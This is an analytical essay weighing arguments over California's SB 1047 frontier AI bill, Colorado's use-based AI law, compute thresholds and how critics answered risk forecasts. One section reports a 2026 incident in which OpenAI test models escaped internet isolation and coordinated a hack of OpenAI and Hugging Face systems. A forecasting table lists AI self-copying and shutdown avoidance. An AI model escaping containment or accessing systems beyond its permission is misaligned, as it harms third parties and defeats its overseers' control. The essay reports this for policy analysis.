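*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, including O'Keefe, made the case for regulating developers before SB 1047 existed. It gave three reasons why the most capable models were a special problem. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. Preventing harm after release is hard because users find ways around safeguards. And models spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation, so a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

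They proposed that governments create safety standards for these models, require developers to register and report, and give regulators power to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. The standards would include risk assessments before release, checks by outside experts and monitoring afterwards. SB 1047 included most of these measures but did not require a licence.

The argument about unexpected abilities is the hardest for a use-based approach to answer. If nobody knows that a model can do something, no legislator will have written a rule for that use, and only the developer has a chance to find out before the public does. The argument about spread supports acting early, but it is less decisive because a government that acts early on poor tests may hold back harmless models, as defenders of open release complained. Some of the paper's authors worked for AI companies, so the suspicion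 that large developers welcome such rules applies here too.

A legislature can regulate both models and their uses, just as it can license explosives and also punish bombings. Werbach noted that the bill did not treat regulating models as a substitute for regulating the systems people build with them.

### Colorado's law on uses

Colorado offers a limited test of the critics' alternative. In May 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Senate, Colorado's governor signed a use-based law, Senate Bill 24-205. It covered "consequential decisions" about individuals in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care, and would have required developers and deployers of AI for such decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was the first comprehensive state law on AI, according to the law firm Jones Walker's guide for companies, *The Colorado AI Law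 You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

Colorado's law was close to what Ng had asked for, since it regulated AI in particular applications with known victims. Technology companies and trade groups opposed it anyway. Chamber of Progress, which had told California's senators that it wanted laws on "specific harms", said that it was not always possible to tell what had made an AI system discriminate, or who was responsible. It urged Colorado to strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then repealed it before it took effect.

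The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 2026, only thirteen days after its introduction. The final votes were 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). According to Jones Walker, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General. From January 1, 2027, companies will have to tell people when software materially influences such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. People can also correct false data and ask for a trained person to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

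The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes close to the approach Ng's motor analogy suggests. A company that makes a component is not a "developer" if someone builds it into a decision-making tool without the company's actual knowledge. The law also exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. But even this law about uses needed a rule for developers. Those who build tools for these decisions must tell their customers what kinds of data they used in training and where the tool falls short, because the customers cannot discover this for themselves, much as a bank cannot test a model for virology.

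As of late November 2026, Colorado's law had not taken effect and its enforcement was uncertain. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April to block the 2024 version, although Musk had supported SB 1047. The Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side, claiming that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection. Colorado and xAI then agreed to a court order that also covers the replacement law. Colorado adopted its final rules on November 19, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption, or until about December 17, to ask the judge to block the law. The Attorney General cannot act on any violation that occurs before the judge rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

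Business groups also objected to the new rules, in terms similar to those used against SB 1047. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute or were "operationally infeasible", and that the state had not calculated what they would cost. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to prepare and objected that the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. These are reasonable requests from companies that must comply within weeks. They also suggest that rules on uses can raise the same problems of vagueness, cost and fear of prosecutors as rules on models.

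Colorado's experience does not show that use-based laws fail. The nearly unanimous votes for the narrower version suggest that legislators can agree on such a law when it requires less. But two and a half years after the first law, no company had to obey either version yet. Neither version was meant to address the catastrophes in SB 1047, and neither would have. An engineered virus or an attack on a power grid involves no hiring tool or lending decision to regulate, so regulating the use there mostly means enforcing the criminal laws that Andreessen Horowitz cited.

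### A breach without a customer

In July 2026, AI models caused harm without the involvement of a criminal user or a product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that several OpenAI models, during internal tests of their hacking ability, got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible was a research model for internal use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) adds that this model was "never intended for public release" and that the company has since deactivated it.

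*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that OpenAI's agents coordinated among themselves. Two of the investigators were from METR, which tests AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They based their account on a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into the environment of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at another service.

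It is hard to say whom a use-based rule would have bound in this case. Ng defines an application as something that meets customers' needs, and there were no customers. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that SB 1047 targeted developers "even if they never commercialize or sell" their models, arguing that regulation normally begins when a company offers a technology to consumers. A rule that began at that point would not have applied to this model. Colorado's law would not have applied either, because the agents were not making decisions about anyone's job or loan.

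A defender of use-based rules could answer that testing is itself a use, and that OpenAI was the user. A law could require anyone who tests AI agents for hacking ability to contain them properly, much as biosafety rules apply to laboratories. This would be a good rule, and in one respect better than SB 1047's, because it would depend on the risk of the activity rather than the size of the model. But it would apply mainly to AI developers, before release, and would concern what their models might do. Anyone who accepted it would give up most of the claim that the law should leave developers alone and regulate those downstream.

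The breach also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the damage depended on the safeguards OpenAI had reduced and the isolation that failed, as well as on the model's abilities. Safety was a property of the whole system, though in this case the developer had built all of it.

SB 1047 would have only partly covered the breach. Its ban on risky models and its duties before release did not apply while a developer was using a model only for training or "reasonable evaluation". If the model was large enough for the bill to cover, then before training began OpenAI would have needed a published safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It would also have had to report the incident within 72 hours, but only if the incident had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A break-in at a website for sharing software was probably not a critical harm itself, and lawyers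 could have disputed whether it showed that one had become more likely.

### Would existing law have been enough?

The critics' best answer is that the law already covers a break-in like this one. Federal law forbids unauthorised access to computers, and people can sue anyone whose carelessness injures them.

The computer-crime statute is a poor fit because its main offences require that a person gain access knowingly or intentionally. A program cannot be prosecuted, and the staff who ran the tests presumably did not want their agents to attack another company. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing and let them continue. Product liability does not fit either, because even its strictest form applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, as Andreessen Horowitz noted in its letter.

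Negligence is more promising. Axios reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the agents, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A plaintiff's lawyer would use that decision to argue that the company ignored a warning. OpenAI could reply that the decision was reasonable given what the staff knew that day. The contracts that usually protect software companies would be less of an obstacle, since Hugging Face had not bought this service from OpenAI. But courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, so Hugging Face's claim might depend on showing damage to its systems or data.

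Critics who rely on negligence law accept the same basic standard for developers that SB 1047 adopted in its final form. A jury in a negligence case would judge the developer's precautions after the damage was done, which is what Ng feared. The bill would have added enforcement by the Attorney General, and duties to test, keep records and report that applied even if no one had yet been harmed.

Those duties matter because a victim needs facts to sue, and the developer has most of them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a 37-page technical report that included the embarrassing alert, and for inviting outside investigators. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which left out the alert on June 27.

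A lawsuit can work reasonably well after a breach like this one, where the victim is a company that can hire lawyers and put a price on its losses. It would work much less well for the harms in SB 1047. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion took a risk that could cause a $500 billion disaster. Even if the courts were certain to make it pay everything it had, it would lose only a tenth of what the disaster cost, so it would have too little reason to be careful. A duty to take precautions does not depend on what the company could pay afterwards.

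## Would the bill have reached start-ups and driven companies away?

The investors who opposed SB 1047 predicted that a bill aimed at the richest AI developers would soon cover ordinary start-ups, and that founders would leave California rather than risk prison. These forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as the forecasts of catastrophe, and they are easier to check.

### Andreessen Horowitz's forecast

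In its August 2 letter, Andreessen Horowitz counted three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's computing threshold for fine-tuned models, up from none sixteen months earlier. The computing used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year, so the firm expected the number of covered models to "at least triple within the year". It said the bill was "a virtual certainty" to reach a large number of start-ups soon.

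The firm was wrong to count Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4, because the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, and none of the three was made that way. There was also no publicly released covered model to fine-tune. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) had pointed out on July 1 that no company had yet released a model trained on 10^26 operations.

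The growth rate of training compute was a better guide to when models would pass the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the largest models would have passed 10^26 about six months later. Models did pass it, as the trend implied, but the first known one came in February 2025, some months later than projected.

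Andreessen Horowitz trusted a trend line for computing, as Amodei had in his Senate testimony. Amodei also had to show that more computing would lead to dangerous abilities, while the firm had to show that small companies would be paying for it. The firm offered little evidence for this. It said that early-stage start-ups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, but supported the claim by saying that several had raised more than that from investors. A company can raise $150 million, spend it on salaries, experiments and three or four models, and never spend close to $100 million on computing for any one of them.

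The firm also compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern smartphone. Those controls limited a machine's speed, while the bill counted the total operations used to train a model. At the firm's cited speed of 15.8 trillion operations per second, an iPhone 14 would need about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

### How the two thresholds worked together

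The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. If a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million today and the price of computing falls 30 percent a year, the same run would cost $70 million next year, which is below the bill's cost threshold.

| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
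|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $34 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $17 million | 5.9 × 10^26 |

After three years the same run costs about $34 million and falls outside the bill. A company would then need almost three times as much computing power to be covered, and slightly more in practice, because the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation. The 30 percent is an assumption, but it is close to what Andreessen Horowitz's argument implies. The firm cited Moore's Law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. If computing power doubles with them, its price falls by about 29 percent a year. The firm used Moore's Law to argue that the bill would soon cover start-ups, but with a dollar threshold, falling prices make that less likely.

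Prices may not fall so smoothly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply. If the price stayed the same, a run of 10^26 operations would still cost $100 million. Whether or not prices fell, no company could have become a developer by training a new model unless it used more than $100 million worth of computing on it.

The firm's growth rate also suggests that training the most powerful models is getting harder for small companies to afford. If training runs grow 4.1-fold a year while computing gets 30 percent cheaper, the largest runs cost about 2.9 times as much each year.

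Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had argued in June that better algorithms would soon let models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations match models trained with that many. He concluded in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". But a model that needs less computing is less likely to pass a computing threshold. His premise supports a different criticism, that the bill would miss capable models trained below the threshold.

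Midha also asked whether training costs included salaries, data, human feedback and earlier runs. The bill counted only the cost of computing, which the developer would reasonably assess using average cloud prices. It was less clear about failed or preliminary runs, and a company near the threshold would have needed legal advice.

### Which companies had passed the thresholds by 2026

Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates training computing from public information. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. Using Epoch's data, Kumar and Manning counted two such public models in April 2025 and about thirty above 10^25. The second was probably OpenAI's GPT-4.5, though OpenAI published no training figure for it.

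In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 would have easily passed the dollar threshold, since the run would have cost $250 million even if computing cost half as much as in the first row of the table. Someone probably trained a larger model in the following year, because Epoch also estimates that training runs grow about fivefold a year. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have almost certainly passed both thresholds too, but outsiders cannot count models whose developers keep the figures private.

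The count partly supports both sides. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok 3, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. If a start-up is any young company funded by venture capital, the bill would have covered at least one within six months of the letter. But xAI had raised billions of dollars, and Musk had supported the bill. None of the known cases is the kind of company most people picture when they hear a law will hurt start-ups.

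A successful start-up can also pass the bill's $100 million threshold quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the later rate, it spends $100 million in about a day.

In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to handle a long list of models or raise their thresholds. Andreessen Horowitz was right that a computing threshold alone would cover more and more models. But Epoch's projection doesn't account for cost, and SB 1047 would not have covered many of the models on the 2030 list if computing had become cheap enough.

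### What the draft of early August left open

The firm complained that regulators could change the computing thresholds from 2027 with no "guardrails". That was an overstatement, since the June text told them, in broad terms, to follow the science and target the models posing the greatest risk. The power could hardly have brought more newly trained models under the bill, because regulators could not change the $100 million minimum training cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 10^25 cost about $10 million, far below that minimum, so lowering the computing threshold would have added almost no models.

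The firm had a good point about fine-tuned models, because the July text set no minimum cost for them, as a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024) shows. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million, which few start-ups would spend on adapting someone else's model. But if prices fell 30 percent a year, the cost would have dropped to about $10 million after three years, and from 2027 regulators could also have lowered the threshold. Without a dollar minimum, the rule could eventually have reached ordinary start-ups.

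The August 15 amendments closed this gap with the $10 million minimum. They also fixed another problem, which Calvin described. A start-up that downloads an open model may not know how much fine-tuning others have already done to it, so the amendments made clear that only the start-up's own fine-tuning would count towards the threshold.

Another law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner (2024), shows that the July text's definition of derivatives had no cost minimum either. That mattered less to start-ups, because creating a derivative did not make anyone a developer.

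### The claim about prison

In June, Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Midha said that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. The claim about jail came from the bill's requirement that developers of covered models certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

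Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction or an honest mistake would not count. He later called the claim "absolutely false" in an interview with Lawfare (2024). He was right about Y Combinator's letter, because failing to foresee misuse was not a crime under the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful case in August. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct", but pointed out that the certificate had to include estimates, such as how much harm a model might reasonably cause and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. An officer who left out a remote danger might later have to persuade a prosecutor that the omission was honest. California law gives this worry a little support, because it treats an unqualified statement by someone who does not know whether it is true as equivalent to a statement the person knows is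 false. An officer could have reduced the risk by presenting the figures as estimates and explaining how the company had reached them. The criminal risk was small and applied only to officers of companies that had trained a covered model.

Wiener also wrote in his letter, incorrectly, that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill's text at the time required harm or an imminent threat for some remedies, but not for civil penalties.

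The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, which left honest officers with less to fear. According to Calvin, existing law on false documents would still have applied to the new statements, so an officer who lied could still have committed a crime.

The firm also predicted in its letter that lawyers would tell companies to protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk, which would make the filings less useful. It cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain volume, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions. The amendments left the incentive to pad the list in place, because the final bill still required an assessment of the harms a model might reasonably cause. The prediction is plausible, although audits and detailed test records would have given the Attorney General more useful information.

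### Would companies have left?

Midha predicted that most start-ups would "simply have to relocate" to friendlier states or countries. That prediction depends on the bill covering most start-ups. A start-up that builds a scheduling app on someone else's model would have had no duties under the bill and nothing to gain from moving.

Leaving California would probably not have helped the few companies that trained covered models. Y Combinator had claimed that companies outside the state would be free of the burden. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, just as the state's privacy law does. No large AI company was likely to give up customers in what he called the world's fifth-largest economy.

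His legal claim was less secure than he made it sound. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill did not mention any connection with California, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. The final text did not settle this. California's privacy law explicitly covers businesses that do business in the state, whereas SB 1047 defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model. A court might have read a similar requirement into SB 1047, but a company could reasonably have hoped that it would not.

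The firm also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it violated the Constitution, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies could escape the bill by leaving California.

As evidence that companies leave California, the firm noted that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. These moves had nothing to do with AI safety rules, and the firm's source on Hewlett Packard Enterprise's move reported that the company was leaving to save costs. The leading AI companies had gathered in and around San Francisco despite the high cost of doing business in California, largely because the engineers and investors were there.

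The firm's other precedent, Apple and Meta keeping AI products out of the European Union, had little to do with AI safety rules, and both companies kept their headquarters in California. Apple brought most of its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025, while the licence for Meta's Llama 4 still barred people and companies based in the EU from using models that process images. The precedent suggests that Californians might have received some models late or not at all, but it is weak evidence that companies would have left the state.

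SB 53, the lighter California law that followed SB 1047, took effect on January 1, 2026. By late November, no frontier developer had announced it was leaving the state or withholding a model there because of the law. Epoch AI was testing new versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that month, and both companies were still based in San Francisco. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which is based in Texas, but Musk had announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, citing a California law about schoolchildren's gender identity.

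SB 53 is a weak test of what SB 1047 would have done. It leaves out SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and yearly outside audit, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which spares start-ups that spend heavily on computing before they earn much. Complying costs a company like Anthropic far less than moving thousands of employees would, so even a company that would have left over SB 1047 had little reason to leave over SB 53. Developers' staying under the lighter law is therefore only slight evidence against the investors' forecast, though their leaving would have been strong evidence for it.

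## How well did each critic answer the forecasts?

Opponents of SB 1047 made firm predictions about what the bill would do to start-ups and open models. They said much less about the prediction they were rejecting, that AI models would soon help people cause mass casualties.

It is fairest to judge them by what they could have known in 2024. By then Amodei had told the Senate that dangerous help with biology might arrive within two to three years. The RAND and OpenAI trials had also found no clear benefit to attackers from the models of the time. The critics therefore had a dated forecast to dispute and some evidence to use against it. Five questions show how far they did so:

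- Does the author name a forecast that they reject?
- Do they state it accurately?
- Do they give evidence against it?
- Do they offer an expectation of their own, with a date or a probability?
- Do they say what would change their mind?

The table applies these questions to four texts against the bill and two in favour of it. The supporters also had to answer the forecast that the bill would stifle innovation and open models. A dash means that the question does not apply because the author named no forecast.

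| Text | Names a forecast? | Accurate? | Evidence against it? | Own expectation, dated or quantified? | What would change their mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, in Fortune | No | – | – | No | No |
| Ng, in TIME | No, only "hypothetical harms" | – | – | No | Partly: research into harms |
| Andreessen Horowitz, letter | Names the harms, but no forecast of them | – | – | Only about computing and covered models | No |
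| LeCun, post on X | Yes, fast progress in AI | In outline | No, only reasons to distrust the forecasters | No | No |
| AI company employees, statement | No | – | – | "Soon", with no probability | No |
| Bengio, in Fortune | Yes, that the bill would stifle innovation | Yes | Some | No | No |

### The critics

Li's article did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other harm on the bill's list, though it referred once to unspecified "misuse". Her main complaint about the bill's aims was that it ignored "bias and deepfakes", and she wrote that it failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". But Wiener had written it to deal with mass-casualty attacks and comparable disasters.

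Li made confident predictions of her own, including that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". She admitted that universities' models fell below the bill's threshold, but said they would cross it if the country moved more AI investment into the public sector. To cross it, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model, and Li did not say when she expected that to happen.

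Ng's TIME article is the only one of the four texts that dismisses the harms as hypothetical. He did not say which harms he meant, who had predicted them, or why they were unlikely. He wrote that AI has far more beneficial uses than harmful ones, but counting uses helps little because one engineered epidemic could do more harm than thousands of useful products could offset.

Ng came closer than the other three to saying what would change his mind. He wanted governments to pay for research into "what might still be unidentified harms" and then regulate the applications that caused them. He did not say what finding would be enough, and the bill had already identified the harms it covered, since its text listed them. Ng also predicted that the bill would make AI "less safe", because researchers find problems by studying open models. This was worth raising because safety was the supporters' main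 concern, but he did not say how large the effect would be.

Andreessen Horowitz accurately described several of the harms the bill targeted and never argued that they were unlikely. It claimed that the bill would do almost nothing about them and called the benefits to California "essentially nil".

That phrase supported the firm's constitutional argument. American courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, so the argument depended on the benefits being small. In the break-even formula, the firm disputed only the share of the harm that the bill would prevent. If that share were zero, the bill would be worthless however likely a catastrophe was.

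The firm supported this estimate only by citing existing criminal law, which does not show how many attackers it will stop. Later in the letter, the firm said the bill had "little marginal benefit", a weaker claim than saying it had almost none. The firm's only forecast with a date and sources was about the number of covered models.

Only LeCun disputed the forecast itself. But in the post that VentureBeat quoted, he attacked the forecasters' experience and judgement and did not say how capable he expected AI to be in two or five years. He also gave no evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks, the two dangers the employees had named.

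*Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes an earlier post in which LeCun praised an article by Ng and predicted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" and slow or stop innovation. LeCun accused others of overconfidence about the future of AI, but he made this prediction with equal confidence.

### The supporters

The employees' statement also gave little evidence, and it did not answer the critics' predictions about what the bill would cost. The signatories may have had a good reason to leave out evidence, since the most relevant test results probably belonged to their employers, but outsiders still had to trust their claims without it.

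Bengio answered his opponents more directly than they had answered the forecasts. He addressed their claim that the bill would punish developers and stifle innovation. He wrote that the $100 million threshold spared small companies. He also wrote, as Marcus did, that the requirements were close to what leading companies had already promised. This second point is useful evidence, because companies that had agreed to test their models could not easily say that testing would ruin them. But a legal duty with penalties is a heavier burden than a voluntary promise. Bengio's comparison of AI with cars, electrical appliances and housing shows that regulated industries can do well, but not that complying with this bill would have been cheap.

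Bengio described the danger only as "foreseeable risks", with no date or probability. His one concrete example was an open model that people used to generate child pornography, a terrible harm but not one of the catastrophes in SB 1047. He had been more specific a week earlier, in the joint letter with Hinton and others. He said that amendments might meet some of the industry's concerns, but he didn't say what evidence would make him worry less about AI.

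### What to expect of an article or a lawyer's letter

Li and Ng each wrote fewer than 800 words for general readers, which is too little space to review the evidence on biological weapons and also explain what is wrong with a bill. But they had room for a sentence or two. Ng could have cited the two biology trials against the forecast that AI would help people make weapons, and said that he would reconsider if a later trial found that AI clearly helped.

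A critic who thinks a bill would fail or be too burdensome even if the danger were real can reasonably leave the forecasts unanswered. Li and Andreessen Horowitz mostly argued this way. Critics who call the harms hypothetical have a stronger duty to answer the forecasts, because their argument depends on the forecasts being wrong or at least unproven.

The firm's chief legal officer had a narrower task, because he was answering Wiener's own letter and readers expect a lawyer to present the client's side. He didn't have to offer evidence for the other side, but he did need to support his own factual claims. None of his letter's 42 footnotes cites evidence on how likely the harms were or how well existing law prevents them.

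LeCun's post on X had even less room and was a brief reaction to news, so it would be unfair to treat it as his whole case. Both he and Ng had discussed AI's dangers at greater length before the fight over SB 1047 peaked.

### What Ng and LeCun had argued elsewhere

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Ng asked to speak to people who were worried about it, and Hinton was one of those he spoke to. Afterwards both said that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done, and that they thought AI models understood the world to some degree. This was a useful start because it identified a technical question that might be dividing the field.

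Ng remained unconvinced by the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. People had described two routes to him, one in which somebody uses AI to make a bioweapon and another in which an AI system destroys humanity without anyone intending it. He found the arguments vague and thought many of them only claimed that it could happen. He compared this to the fear that radio signals from Earth might lead aliens to find and destroy us, which nobody can disprove either.

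In his newsletter that December, he described an experiment with GPT-4. He gave the model a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. The model never used the function, however he worded the request, and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

This was more evidence than he offered in TIME. It counts against the idea that a model like GPT-4 would readily kill people as a means to some harmless goal. It is weak evidence about later models, or about how a model would respond to a user who wants help doing harm. The experiment was also a simple example of the testing that SB 1047 would have required of developers.

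LeCun argued on technical grounds that language models could not reach human-level intelligence. These models write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course about 37 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time.

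The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a model can never recover from an error. People correct slips in long calculations, and a model might do the same. The day after LeCun's post about the employees, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to notice and correct its mistakes. Errors may also become rarer as models improve, which would allow much longer answers. At an error rate of 0.001 percent per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens would stay correct about 95 percent of the time.

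LeCun's other main argument was that text alone could not teach a machine how the physical world works. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^15 bytes, or about 50 times the text used to train a large language model. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since much of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, and people born blind grow up with normal intelligence.

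If LeCun was right, his argument supports the critics on biological weapons, where the hardest steps may require practical skill with living material, but much less on cyberattacks, because code is text.

LeCun also made predictions. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. In January 2022 he had told Fridman that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun deserves credit for making a claim that others could test, but its failure was a reason to be less sure of his other claims about the limits of language models.

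LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto in June 2023. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. In the debate and in interviews that month, LeCun argued that engineers would design future systems with safe objectives and improve them gradually. He said that asking now how to make them safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a jet airliner safe.

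The comparison is reasonable, but if nobody knows how future systems will work, LeCun could not be sure that engineers would make them safe. Bengio also worried that people might deliberately give a powerful system a destructive goal, and a safe design does not help if they can build or modify their own. About two thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and only a few percent changed sides.

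### A study in which sceptics and worriers had to answer each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament on existential risk, held a smaller and more demanding exercise in April and May 2023. The exercise, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

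Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. Many were recruited through Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI risk and also paid for the study.

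The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, each spoke to someone from the other group, summarised that person's view and looked for "cruxes". A crux was an event, usually before 2030, that would change their forecasts if it happened or if it did not. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the best of them. Most of these forecasts took about ten minutes, and four took about an hour.

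The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

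The table shows some of the events the participants considered. The figures are medians, and the last two columns give the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
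| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | Concerned | 80% | 21% | 21% |
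| | Sceptics | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Because each figure is a separate median, the numbers in a row do not always fit together exactly.

Each group would have changed its forecasts most if people it already trusted had changed theirs. Apart from that, the concerned group cared most about whether researchers could make AI safe and about a war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about evidence of AI seeking power or interfering in an election on its own.

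The first event in the table was the best crux that the groups shared. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how its outcome would affect a typical pair, who started 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned person would become much more worried. If testers found nothing, it would shrink to about 19 points. On average, learning the outcome would narrow the gap by only about one point.

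The sceptics' low risk estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can think it at most 10 percent likely that some event will raise their estimate to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. So a critic who says "I don't expect to change my mind" may be consistent. But the sceptics in the study could still name an event that would raise their estimate tenfold, which none of the four critics of SB 1047 did in the texts discussed above.

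Learning that the government had made testing compulsory would not have changed the median forecast in either group. This does not show that participants thought testing was useless. They mostly treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like by then, and a government might require tests because AI had become more dangerous, which could cancel out any benefit. A question about cyberattacks also made almost no difference to either group's forecasts. Both results concern existential catastrophe, while SB 1047 also covered much smaller disasters.

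The sample was small, and the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed. But a later paper, *Why They Disagree* (2025), had a similar result. It applied an algorithm to arguments about AI on Fridman's podcast and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than moral values. If so, asking critics for dates, probabilities and evidence addresses much of what divides the two sides.

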